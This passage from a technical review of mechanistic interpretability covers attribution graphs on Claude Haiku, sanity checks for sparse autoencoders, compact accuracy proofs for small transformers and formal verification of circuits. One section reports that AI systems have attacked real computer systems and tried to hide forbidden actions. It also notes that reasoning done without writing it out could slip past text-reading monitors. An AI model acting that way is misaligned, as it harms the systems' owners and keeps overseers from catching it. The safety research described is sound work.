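Fixing attention and normalisation makes step 3 simple, because everything between two features is then linear. The effect of feature $s$ on feature $t$ is the activation of $s$ times a weight, and the total input to $t$ is the sum of these effects:

$$h_t=\sum_s a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

For example, if a feature receives 1.0 from one feature, −0.6 from another and 0.4 from error terms, its input is 0.8. To prune the graph, the researchers sum influence over all paths with the same kind of series that CAGE uses for tokens.

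On the chosen prompt, the adapted model reproduces the original's activations and output exactly. This is not evidence that the features are right, because the error terms are defined to make up whatever the transcoders miss. If an MLP outputs 10 and the transcoder predicts 7, the error term is 3. With a useless transcoder that always predicts 0, the error term would be 10 and the match would still be exact.

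Like the completeness of Integrated Gradients, an exact sum also does not establish how the original model would respond to a change. Ameisen and colleagues compare their adapted model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and can diverge from it elsewhere. They treat the graph as a hypothesis and test it by intervening on the original model.

### From Dallas to Austin

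In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". They wanted to know whether Haiku first works out that the state is Texas or has memorised the answer. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to activate a group of features that promotes the word "Austin". The graph contains a shortcut alongside this two-step route.

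The researchers then suppressed each group of features in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas group but hardly affected the features that promote naming a capital, and Haiku named other state capitals. When the researchers suppressed the features that promote naming a capital, Haiku gave answers that were not capitals.

They also replaced the Texas features with California features, found with a matching prompt about Oakland. Haiku then answered "Sacramento". This is the strongest evidence in the example because the graph predicted a specific new answer. The result shows that Haiku can use an internal representation of the state to choose the capital, but it doesn't show how much the original answer depended on the shortcut.

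Some of the agreement between the graph and the experiments is automatic. The experiments hold activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so before that layer the effects on other features must match the direct effects in the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in Haiku's output, and they chose their labels and groups before measuring any effects.

Other choices make success easier. Ameisen and colleagues typically tried several layer ranges and used the one with the largest effect. They also suppressed features by setting them to negative values, which never occur in ordinary runs. A change that large could influence the output through pathways the model does not normally use, as Makelov and colleagues found with swaps in GPT-2.

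In a second example, Haiku completes a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" are already active at the line break, before Haiku writes the second line. The researchers suppressed these features and activated one for "green", which they had found in another poem. This changed the probability of the final word only when they did it at the line break. The other positions serve as a control, because general damage from a large intervention would be unlikely to produce such a specific pattern. The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they studied, either because Haiku does not always plan or because the transcoder missed the relevant features.

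The results for addition were more mixed. For 36 + 59, the graph shows one pathway for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the total. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Haiku answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should then have given 92, from 6 + 6, but Haiku answered 91. The experiment is stronger evidence for separate pathways than for any exact account of what happens inside them.

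### How well the substitute matches the original

Ameisen and colleagues measured agreement between the models in several ways. Lindsey and colleagues estimated how often the graphs were informative.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Prompts on which the replacement model, without error terms, had the same most probable next token as the 18-layer model | 50% |
| Average error in reconstructing MLP outputs | 11.5% for the 18-layer model, 21.7% for Haiku |
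| Rank correlation between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect of removing it from the original model | 0.72 |
| Similarity in the direction of the two models' responses to the same change, one layer later (1 is identical) | About 0.8 |
| Prompts for which Haiku's graph gave the researchers satisfying insight | About a quarter |

The 50% figure covers only prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence. Agreement may be higher on ordinary text, which includes many easy tokens. The last row is a rough, subjective estimate. Lindsey and colleagues describe their published examples as successes that capture only a small fraction of Haiku's mechanisms.

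Error terms matter more in a graph than one would expect from the reconstruction figures, because a trace that reaches one cannot continue. In one graph for the 18-layer model, features and prompt tokens supplied about 80% of the input to important nodes and error terms supplied the rest, but only 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt. The losses compound along a path. If 80% of the input can be traced at every step, 64% can be traced through two steps and 41% through four. This is a reason to prefer cross-layer transcoders, which shorten the paths. With a separate transcoder for each layer, only 37% of the influence could be traced to the prompt.

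Error terms sometimes obscure what a user most wants to know. For example, Haiku refused a malware request disguised with scrambled spelling and capital letters. Nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words in its graph were error terms, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace what had triggered the refusal.

Comparing how the original and substitute models respond to the same change is the most direct test of whether they work alike. Their responses were fairly similar one layer after the change but diverged quickly over later layers. Larger transcoders reconstructed activations better but did slightly worse on this test, so adding features may not solve the problem.

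The shorter paths may be a source of error. In a graph built with separate transcoders for each layer, features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforce each other over several layers. The cross-layer version reduces this to a single step. If the original model builds up the answer gradually, the simpler graph misrepresents the mechanism.

### What the graph leaves out

Because the attention patterns are fixed, a graph can show what information moved between positions but not why. For example, when a text mentions Aunt Sally and later repeats the word "Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally" because that word followed "Aunt" before, but the graph only links the earlier "Sally" to the output. Similarly, when Haiku correctly picks option B, 1945, as the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer to features at option B but doesn't show how Haiku identified B as correct.

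The same gap would affect the indirect-object task. The S-inhibition heads work mainly by turning the name movers' attention away from "John", so a graph with fixed attention would leave out the step that identifies the right name. The intervention experiments in *Circuit Tracing* do not reveal such omissions, because they keep attention fixed too.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extend the graphs to cover attention. The query and the key that determine an attention score are both sums of contributions from features, so the score splits into one term for each pair:

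$$\Big(\sum_i q_i\Big)\cdot\Big(\sum_j k_j\Big)=\sum_{i,j}q_i\cdot k_j$$

A hundred active features at each position give 10,000 terms for one head and one pair of positions. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* uses a single run of the original model to identify the signals that cause attention, so it needs no substitute model.

Graphs also omit inactive features, although a feature's inactivity can be a cause of the output. Haiku has features that promote declining to answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. If this suppression leads Haiku to invent an answer, the suppressed features will not appear in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues found the suppressed features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about a fictional Michael Batkin. This comparison works when a researcher already suspects what is missing.

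Labels are another source of error. When the researchers labelled arithmetic features from examples of text, they thought one feature represented any total ending in 5, but it represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They found the mistake by running all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, but no such complete check exists for a feature labelled "harmful request".

### Features in random networks

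These graphs are useful only if the learned features reflect something the model uses. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomly weighted versions of the same models. A language model described 100 features from each autoencoder, then used the descriptions to judge which highlighted tokens had really activated a feature. In many settings, especially with larger models, the features of random and trained networks scored about equally well. A control that gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared scored close to chance.

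Critics replied that this result mostly reflects features that respond to a single token, which are the easiest to describe and can be found by an autoencoder even in a random network. Heap and colleagues' data support this reply. In random networks, features responded to one or a few tokens at every layer, while in trained networks they responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. The paper claims only that a high average score for the descriptions does not show that autoencoders find more in trained networks. It does not rule out that they do.

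Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, instead kept the trained model and restricted the autoencoder. Its feature directions started at random values and could move only a limited distance during training. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for how well descriptions predicted activations, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of editing facts, they scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones scored 0.72.

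The restricted directions were only partly random, however, because training could turn each one by up to 37 degrees and so determine as much as 36% of its squared length. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, and the share of variation in the activations that one type of autoencoder could reproduce fell from 0.85 to 0.58.

The editing test, like the Texas experiment, swaps features. It replaces features of Paris with features of Tokyo and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still correctly names the language spoken in Paris. If heavily restricted features can pass this test, a successful swap is weak evidence that a dictionary has divided the activations into the model's own units. It is better evidence that the activations contain information about the country or state and that the model uses that information.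 Korznikov and colleagues did not test transcoders, so it would be worth repeating the Texas experiment with a transcoder restricted in the same way.

Another experiment showed that autoencoders can reconstruct activations well while learning the wrong features. It used artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. In the more realistic version, some directions were much more common than others. All four types of autoencoder reproduced about 71% of the variation in that version, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most common.

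As Korznikov and colleagues note, earlier work also found that the features an autoencoder learns depend on its random starting values. Two transcoders could similarly give different graphs for the same output, and each graph would be exact once its own error terms were included.

### Later tools and a change of priorities

In May 2025, Anthropic released open tools for making attribution graphs. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath report that researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, then replicated and extended the work.

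In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire questions the need for a substitute model. He argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition and that most neurons are understandable in models with up to trillions of parameters. He attributes the fact that almost no last-layer neurons made sense in InceptionV1, an early image model, largely to flaws in its architecture. With later architectural improvements but the same model size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were understandable.

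If Cammarata is right about language models, a graph of neurons would describe the original network directly and would need no error terms for a transcoder's mistakes. It would still have to account for attention and redundant causes. He calls the idea a working hypothesis, and there is some evidence against it. Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoder features clearly outperformed the 18-layer model's raw neurons on their measures, though better tools for reading neurons could narrow that gap.

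Other researchers have become less ambitious about explaining models completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's team said it had shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering towards solving specific safety problems and measuring progress on them.

Anthropic's interpretability team also changed its priorities a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team's main goal had been to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. This has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on work that could help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

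Lindsey also points to more urgent needs. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so monitors that read only text could miss more. AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know why.

The team still expects interpretability to help with monitoring and investigations. Translating activations into text is proving more tractable than fully explaining mechanisms, and Anthropic is building production monitors on such tools, although the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. It is also developing simpler ways to read out concepts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of the Jacobian lens, which averages the model's local slopes over many token positions to produce one linear map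 per layer. In their tests, the new version more reliably revealed the intermediate concepts a model used in its reasoning.

A monitor can be useful without a complete causal account, because it can raise an alarm when it detects an activation pattern that reliably accompanies bad behaviour. Investigators who want to know whether a particular instruction led a model to attack a system need evidence from interventions.

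## Proofs of accuracy built from an explanation

Another way to test an explanation of a network is to use it to prove how accurate the network is. Someone who knows how a network finds its answers should be able to show that they are right without checking every input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses an explanation of a small transformer to prove a minimum accuracy for it, and compares different proofs by their length and the tightness of their bounds.

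### The largest of four numbers

The model receives four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. It has one layer with a single attention head and no MLP. Gross and colleagues trained 151 copies from different random starting points, each on less than 2.5% of the $64^4\approx16.8$ million possible inputs. On average, the models answer 99.92% of all inputs correctly.

The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to into the output. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. The largest number therefore gets about 93% of the attention if it is 3 above each of the others, but only 53% if it is 1 above them. Copying is reliable except for numbers below about 7, which are rarely the largest of four. The order of the numbers hardly matters. When the researchers removed position information from the attention scores, accuracy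 stayed at 99.9%.

### A program and an argument

The theorems all have the form

$$\mathbb{E}_{(l,t)\sim\mathcal D}\big[f(l,M(t))\big]\ge b$$

where $M$ is the model, $\mathcal D$ is a distribution over inputs $t$ and their correct answers $l$, and $f$ scores the output. Here every input is equally likely and $f$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, so $b$ is a lower bound on accuracy.

A proof consists of a program $C$ that reads the weights and returns a number, and a mathematical argument that $C(M')$ never exceeds the true accuracy of $M'$, for any network $M'$ of this architecture. Running $C$ on the trained weights gives $b$. The argument is short and covers all the models, so the length of a proof is roughly the number of operations $C$ performs.

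Since the argument covers every network, a wrong explanation can lead to a weak theorem but not to a false one. This requires $C$ to use the worst possible behavior for whatever the explanation leaves out, which Gross and colleagues call pessimal ablation. It has to cover every value a component could take, whereas an ordinary ablation tests only one replacement.

Suppose the explained part of a network scores the right answer at least 5 points above any other answer. If the unexplained parts can provably change that lead by at most 3 points, the network's answer is certainly right. If the smallest limit that can be proved is 6 points, the program has to count the input as an error, even if the actual change is 0.1.

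These theorems assume exact real arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Gross and colleagues leave bounding the rounding error to future work.

### Shorter proofs and looser bounds

The researchers wrote 102 versions of $C$. This table gives average results for six of them. The last column counts the free parameters that a proof must still check case by case, which they use to measure how much the proof leaves unexplained.

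| Proof | Proved accuracy | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 0.9992 | $2^{47}$ | $2^{30}$ |
| Cubic | 0.953 | $2^{25}$ | $2^{14}$ |
| Sub-cubic | 0.70 | $2^{21}$ | $2^{13}$ |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging step described below | 0.35 | $2^{21}$ | $2^{13}$ |
| Sub-cubic, with attention scores reduced to one direction | 0.68 | $2^{22}$ | $2^{12}$ |
| The same, without multiplying out the attention matrices | 0.32 | $2^{21}$ | $2^{12}$ |

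The brute-force program runs the model on every input. It gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding.

The cubic proof relies on attention computing a weighted average. An average is most extreme when all the weight that can move goes to the most extreme item, so the program only needs to check sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. For the input 10, 50, 30, 20, these include 10, 50, 10, 20 and 30, 50, 30, 20. If the model is right on all such sequences built from an input's own numbers, it is right on that input. The number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of its fourth power. The program also assumes the least favourable order for the numbers, which weakens the bound only slightly because the order hardly matters. The proof is about four million times shorter than brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees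 is less than five percentage points lower.

A program that runs in less than cubic time can't check every combination of three numbers, so it has to rely on the mechanism. Attention falls off so quickly that any number far enough below the largest has little influence. The program can therefore replace all such numbers with the worst one and check only that case. If another number is too close to the largest, the program counts the input as an error without checking it. In the model that Gross and colleagues examined most closely, this loses about 6.9% of inputs.

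Much of the remaining loss comes from bounding parts of the network separately. Suppose one part adds $y$ to a score and another subtracts $y$, where $y$ can be anything from 0 to 10. The sum is always 0, but a program that finds the worst case for each part separately uses $y=0$ for the first and $y=10$ for the second, and gets −10. Moving the average behaviour of one part into the other before looking for the worst case leaves only small variations to be bounded separately. This averaging step raises the sub-cubic bound from 0.35 to 0.70.

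The proofs in the last two rows of the table use more of the explanation, treating attention scores as depending almost entirely on a number's size. They save no operations in a model this small, because checking the copying step now takes most of the computation. Gross and colleagues found no way to check that step with little computation, and they take this as a sign that they don't fully understand how the weights carry it out.

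Across all the proofs, more understanding goes with shorter proofs and looser bounds. The researchers compare this to compression, where a shorter description usually loses more detail. Within one type of proof, however, the bound is tighter for models that fit the explanation better.

The computation saved grows quickly with the size of the task. For the task of finding the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about $2^{148}$ operations, or $10^{21}$ times the computation used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof takes under two minutes and guarantees an average accuracy of 88.4%.

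### Small errors that multiply

The low bound in the table's last row comes from a problem that is likely to be much worse in larger models. The attention scores are the product of four matrices. After the researchers removed the main patterns from each matrix, what remained looked like noise. The proof has to put an upper limit on how much the product of these remainders could change the relative attention paid to two numbers.

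In one model, the true maximum was about 1.85. For comparison, a difference of 1 between two numbers changes the same scores by about 7, so the leftovers matter less than a third of one step. The limit that a program can prove depends on how much of the multiplication it performs:

| How the program limits the leftover | Proved limit | Equivalent difference between two numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Compute the product and look (exact) | 1.85 | 0.3 |
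| Compute the product, then use its largest singular value | 10.7 | 1.5 |
| Multiply the largest singular values of the four matrices | 43 | 6 |
| Combine row-by-row limits for the four matrices | 97 | 14 |
| Multiply the overall sizes (Frobenius norms) of the four matrices | 2,732 | 390 |

The last limit is useless because no two inputs differ by more than 63. The row-by-row limit takes the least compute of the usable ones, and switching to it lowered this model's proved accuracy from 0.64 to 0.29.

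All these limits are correct, but the ones that take little compute allow for the worst direction of each matrix lining up with the worst direction of the next. In the real model these directions don't line up, and Gross and colleagues know of no short reason why. They suspect there often isn't one, because noise has no structure for an explanation to describe.

Multiplying singular values overestimates the true effect of four matrices by a factor of about 23. If every further group of four multiplied the overestimate by the same factor, forty matrices would give an overestimate of $23^{10}\approx4\times10^{13}$. Large language models have hundreds of matrices, with nonlinear steps between them. A proof could avoid the overestimate by computing more of the network exactly, but that brings back the computation that the explanation was supposed to remove.

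### Modular addition and permutations

Two later projects extended the method to networks with a nonlinear layer. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studied transformers that add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. Researchers had already found that these networks represent numbers as angles and that the MLP doubles an angle, but they had established the doubling only by trying every input.

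Yip and colleagues found that the neurons approximate an integral:

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\mathrm{ReLU}\big[\cos(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\phi)\big]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi=\tfrac{2}{3}\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big)$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the inputs, $c$ is a possible answer and $k$ is one of a few frequencies the network uses. The right-hand side is largest when $c$ is the correct answer. Each neuron has its own value of $\phi$ and contributes one rectangle to a numerical estimate of the area under the curve.

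Checking how evenly the rectangles are spaced takes time proportional to the number of neurons. The resulting upper bounds on relative error ranged from 0.48 to 0.70 for the four frequencies of the main model, while the actual errors were 0.03 to 0.05. The bounds are loose because the proof assumes that the curve moves away from every rectangle as steeply as it can. In reality, an excess in one place partly cancels a shortfall next to it. The bounds also apply to the MLP's output, and a relative error of 0.5 there doesn't establish that the network gives the right answer.

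In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used proofs to compare rival explanations of networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. There are 120 rearrangements, so the networks have 14,400 possible inputs. One earlier paper had explained such networks with matrices that represent the rearrangements, and another with sets of rearrangements (cosets) that a neuron treats alike. Wu and colleagues found further structure that connects the two explanations.

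Their program takes the weights and an explanation, and its answer must never exceed the true accuracy, whatever the explanation contains. It works in four steps:

1. It builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. It finds how far the idealised network puts the right answer ahead of the nearest wrong one. Under the new explanation, symmetry makes this lead the same for every input, so a single run is enough.
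3. It limits how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.
4. It counts the inputs for which the lead is larger than the possible difference.

Of 100 trained networks, the new explanation gave a bound of at least 95% for 45, in about a third of the time brute force takes. For most of the rest, the bound was 0%. When the researchers inspected these networks, they found that many lacked part of the structure the explanation describes, such as some of the required neurons. They had not noticed these gaps before the proofs revealed them.

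In this case, attempting a proof tested the coset explanation more strictly than causal interventions did. A program based on the explanation gave an accuracy bound of 0% for every network, while interventions designed to test the explanation gave similar results on a network where it cannot be true.

### Whether a good proof identifies the mechanism

Wu and colleagues regard a tight bound as strong evidence for an explanation and a vacuous bound as only weak evidence against it, because someone may have turned a good explanation into a proof clumsily. They are clearly right about vacuous bounds, since the coset explanation describes something real about the neurons and its bound was still zero.

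Whether a proof supports an explanation depends on what the explanation claims. A short proof of a tight bound shows that the network has the structure the proof uses, since the bound would otherwise fail. It also shows that the explained parts are sufficient for the right answer, whatever the other parts do within their proved limits. This is a stronger result than the sufficiency Wang and colleagues showed for their indirect-object circuit, because they tested only one kind of replacement on a sample of sentences.

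However, the theorem is about accuracy on ordinary inputs, and explanations that agree on all of those inputs can still disagree about interventions. For example, either description of the earlier network with neurons $E$ and $B$ could support a proof of perfect accuracy, but only one is right about what happens when $B$ alone is turned on. Similarly, in cases of overdetermination, where two pathways each produce the right answer, a proof can rely on one and show only that the other does no harm, so a reader would not learn that the second pathway is also sufficient.

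A short proof may also explain less than expected. The cubic proof relies mainly on the architecture and on order hardly mattering, and Gross and colleagues admit that most of the insight in their proofs has the form "this varies more than that". In the modular addition networks, a useful bound was possible even though the explanation was incomplete. The formula for the integral, with a factor that depends on $a-b$, explained 86% of the variation in the network's output scores, but a simpler formula without that factor explained 98%. Yip and colleagues traced the difference to weaker frequencies in the same neurons, which compensate where the main frequencies fail.

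In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compare four approaches to interpretability using criteria from the philosophy of science. They consider compact proofs promising because this approach takes many of those criteria into account. They also hold that explanatory theories can be falsified but never proved true. Both judgements fit these results, since the proofs establish a property of the network, and their length and tightness are evidence about the explanation.

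### Estimates in place of proofs

Worst-case reasoning can make errors multiply. One response is to assume that unexplained errors are independent unless there is a reason to think otherwise. A hundred independent errors of +1 or −1 typically add up to about 10 in either direction, while a worst-case proof has to allow for 100. Gross and colleagues suggested this approach, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their project, has made it a main part of its research.

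The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* sets a standard for such estimates, called the matching sampling principle. The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on random inputs. ARC conjectures that for every architecture there is an estimator $\mathbb G$ that does at least as well in the same amount of time, given the weights $\theta$ and an explanation $\pi$ no longer than a constant multiple of the weights. With time for $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of the network, its error should satisfy

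$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(\mathbb G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon)-\mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big]\le\varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big]$$

where $c$ is a random part of the input that specifies the question. Without it, the explanation could simply state the answer.

The estimator also has to be "mechanistic", a term ARC has not formally defined. Roughly, it must never assume that inputs it has not examined resemble those it has. If a network outputs 1 on all hundred of the $n$-bit inputs examined, and the explanation gives no reason to expect the same of other inputs, the estimate should be $100/2^n$, not 1.

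Researchers hope that such estimators will far outperform sampling on rare events. If a catastrophe requires three independent failures, each with a probability of one in a million, sampling would need about $10^{18}$ runs to observe one catastrophe. Someone who knows that the catastrophe requires these three failures, and that they are independent, can estimate each probability separately with about three million runs in total.

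In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate the average output of networks with random weights without running any input through them. Their algorithm starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates, layer by layer, the averages and covariances of the activations and, if needed, higher-order statistics that measure how far the distribution is from a bell curve. With four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it was in some cases more than 100 times as efficient as sampling. Wu and colleagues also prove that, for wide enough networks of fixed depth with polynomial activation functions and a small enough target error, it is faster than sampling by a factor equal to the width.

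Unlike the earlier guarantees, this one limits the average error over all random choices of weights, so it does not rule out a large error for a particular network. Trained networks are harder still, because training creates the kind of structure that makes errors add up instead of cancelling. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) reported partial progress in 2025 on networks with two layers of weights, where only the second layer was trained. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), an ARC researcher writes that the team does not yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of detecting structure and using it in an estimate.

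Unlike the explanations of Gross and colleagues, ARC's may be as large and unreadable as the network itself, and the estimator need not be able to check them. A false explanation could therefore produce a false estimate, whereas in Gross and colleagues' proofs it could only weaken the bound. ARC responds that a procedure that builds the explanation during training could be proved accurate on average, so nobody would have to check each explanation.

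### What a theorem about open-ended text would need

Both approaches require a formal distribution of inputs and a formal score, and neither exists for open-ended text. For the task of finding the largest of four numbers, $\mathcal D$ is a list of 16.8 million equally likely inputs. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so there are roughly $10^{470}$ possible prompts of 100 tokens, nearly all of them gibberish. A theorem that weighted them equally would be almost uninformative about prompts that people write. The ARC overview suggests learning the distribution of real prompts from samples while still analysing the model mechanistically. It treats the two differently because training may have shaped the model to look good, whereas nature has not been shaped that way. The theorem would then hold only for the fitted distribution.

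The score is harder to define, although some properties of text have formal definitions, such as whether a program passes its tests or whether an answer contains a certain string. Gross and colleagues' method can also bound log-loss, which measures how much probability a model gives to a reference text, but a good answer may look nothing like the reference. A second network could score the output instead, but the proof would then have to cover both networks, and it would establish only that the second network gives the output a high score.

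The method used in the group-operation proofs could avoid the need to define a correct answer. Their third step limits the distance between the real network and the idealised one, which is meaningful even when there is no correct answer. For text, the theorem could state that the explanation and the model give nearly the same probabilities for the next token. If the two distributions differ by at most $\delta$ in total variation after every possible prefix, the distributions over whole texts of $T$ tokens differ by at most $T\delta$. To guarantee a difference of at most 10% over 200 tokens, this bound requires $\delta\le0.0005$. No existing explanation of a language model comes close to predicting the model's full next-token distribution that accurately.

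## Circuits and sufficient inputs checked by formal verification

Neural-network verification aims to prove that no input in a stated set leads to a forbidden output. This is stricter than proving average accuracy, since a network with a proved average accuracy of 95% can still fail on one input in twenty, and the proof may not show which ones. Verification is most often used to show that tiny changes to an image cannot change how a network classifies it. Researchers have also applied it to explanations, to prove that a circuit's output always matches its network's or that the unhighlighted parts of an input cannot change the answer.

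### Proving that no input breaks a rule

A verifier takes a network, a condition on the inputs and a description of the forbidden outputs. It either proves that no input meeting the condition produces a forbidden output or finds one that does.

The simplest method passes ranges of numbers through the network. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* illustrates it with a small network that takes the inputs 0, 1 and 1 and gives class 1 a score of 15 and class 2 a score of 46. Suppose the last two inputs stay at 1 while the first can be anything from 0 to 1. One hidden neuron computes $2x_1+2x_2+x_3$, so its value must be between 3 and 5. The same calculation for every neuron gives a range of 15 to 22 for class 1 and 46 to 55 for class 2. The ranges don't overlap, so class 2 has the higher score for every possible value of the first input.

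If the ranges had overlapped, the result would have been inconclusive, because the calculation ignores that neurons share inputs, so its ranges can include combinations that never occur. Better verifiers track some of these dependencies, and if the result is still unclear, they split the region into pieces and check each one. For networks built from ReLUs, this can give an exact answer, but the problem is NP-complete, and no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case. Researchers therefore set a time limit and accept that some answers will be "unknown".

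### Circuits that agree over a whole region

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a verifier to search for circuits. Let $f_G$ be the full network's output and $f_C$ the output when only circuit $C$ runs normally and the removed parts $\bar C$ have fixed values $\alpha$. The circuit is input-robust if

$$\big|f_C(z\mid\bar C=\alpha)-f_G(z)\big|\le\delta\quad\text{for every }z\in Z$$

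Here $Z$ contains every input within a small distance of a few example images, and $\delta$ is the largest difference allowed.

Verifiers check one network at a time, so Hadad and colleagues join two copies of the network into one. Both copies receive the same input, but the second has its removed parts fixed at $\alpha$. Outputs are forbidden when the two copies differ by more than $\delta$.

A circuit is patching-robust if it still gives the right output on an example $x$ when the removed parts take the values they have on any input in $Z$. The check runs the first copy on an input $z$ from $Z$ and passes the activations of the removed parts to the second copy, which runs on $x$. This is activation patching with a proof that covers infinitely many source inputs. A third copy makes it possible to check both kinds of robustness together.

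Patching robustness is a weak requirement when the region is small. If $z$ is almost identical to $x$, the removed parts receive almost the values they would have had anyway. The guarantee therefore shows that small changes in the removed parts don't matter, but the parts themselves may still matter a great deal. In one run, the search removed every component and the empty circuit still passed the combined test, though Hadad and colleagues excluded this case. Wang and colleagues' ablations in GPT-2 were more demanding, because their averages erased the information about which name was repeated.

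### Four grades of minimality

Researchers usually want the smallest circuit that works, but "smallest" can mean several things. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has two binary inputs and six nodes:

$$v_1=x_2,\quad v_2=v_3=x_1,\quad v_4=v_5=x_1\oplus x_2,\quad v_6=0$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means "exclusive or", which gives 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. The output is the exclusive or of all six nodes. Pairs of equal nodes cancel, so the output always equals $x_2$. Removing a node means setting its value to 0.

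The last column of this table gives the number of faithfulness checks for a network with 72 components, the size of the largest search in the paper:

| Grade | Requirement | Example | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some component breaks the circuit | All six nodes | About 7, by repeated halving |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | $v_1,v_2,v_3$ | Up to 2,628, in repeated passes |
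| Subset-minimal | Removing any set of components breaks it | $v_2,v_4$ | 72, in one pass, under a condition explained below |
| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit has fewer components | $v_1$ | Up to $2^{72}\approx5\times10^{21}$, by trying every circuit |

Hadad and colleagues mistakenly give the first five nodes as an example of a circuit that is quasi-minimal but not locally minimal. Removing any one of the five changes the output, so the circuit is also locally minimal. The full network is a correct example, because $v_6$ can be removed without changing the output.

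The locally minimal circuit shows another weakness of removing components one at a time. Removing $v_2$ or $v_3$ alone makes the circuit incorrect, but removing both leaves $v_1$, which is correct on its own. Overdetermination is the opposite case, where either component can be removed alone but not both together.

If adding components to a working circuit never breaks it, a property called monotonicity, then a single pass that removes each component it can without breaking the circuit produces a subset-minimal circuit. The example is not monotonic, because $v_1$ works and $v_1,v_2$ does not. Hadad and colleagues prove that two conditions together guarantee monotonicity. The first is that the circuit passes both robustness tests, with a patching region that includes the input region. The second is that any values that different components take on different inputs can also occur together on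 one input.

In a layered network, the last requirement fails whenever the second layer's activations vary within the region. The first layer's activations determine the second's, so first-layer activations from one input cannot occur with different second-layer activations from another. A single pass may still find a subset-minimal circuit in this case, but the theorem does not guarantee it. The robustness guarantees still hold because the verifier checks them directly.

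To avoid trying every circuit, Hadad and colleagues look for blocking sets, groups of components from which every working circuit needs at least one member. The smallest selection that includes a member of each known blocking set gives a lower limit on the size of any working circuit. If that selection works, it is the smallest possible circuit. This result also assumes monotonicity. Even in a network with 34 neurons, checking groups of up to three took thousands of verifier calls per image.

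None of these grades makes a circuit unique. In the example, 16 of the 64 possible circuits always output $x_2$, and five of those are subset-minimal: $v_1$ alone, and the four pairs that combine $v_2$ or $v_3$ with $v_4$ or $v_5$. A proof that the pair $v_2,v_4$ is correct and subset-minimal does not rule out $v_1$, which shares no node with it. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) states more generally that proof and verification methods certify behaviour without identifying a unique true circuit.

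Under a stricter test, each removed node could take either value it ever has, independently of the others. A circuit would then need all of the first five nodes to be right every time, so those five would be the only minimal circuit here, though a much larger one.

### Results on small vision networks

Hadad and colleagues tested their method on four image networks. They compared verified circuits with circuits from the same search when it checked only the example images. This table shows the results for input robustness, with average circuit sizes:

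| Network's task | Components | Size, sampled | Size, verified | Sampled circuits that were robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 34 neurons | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% |
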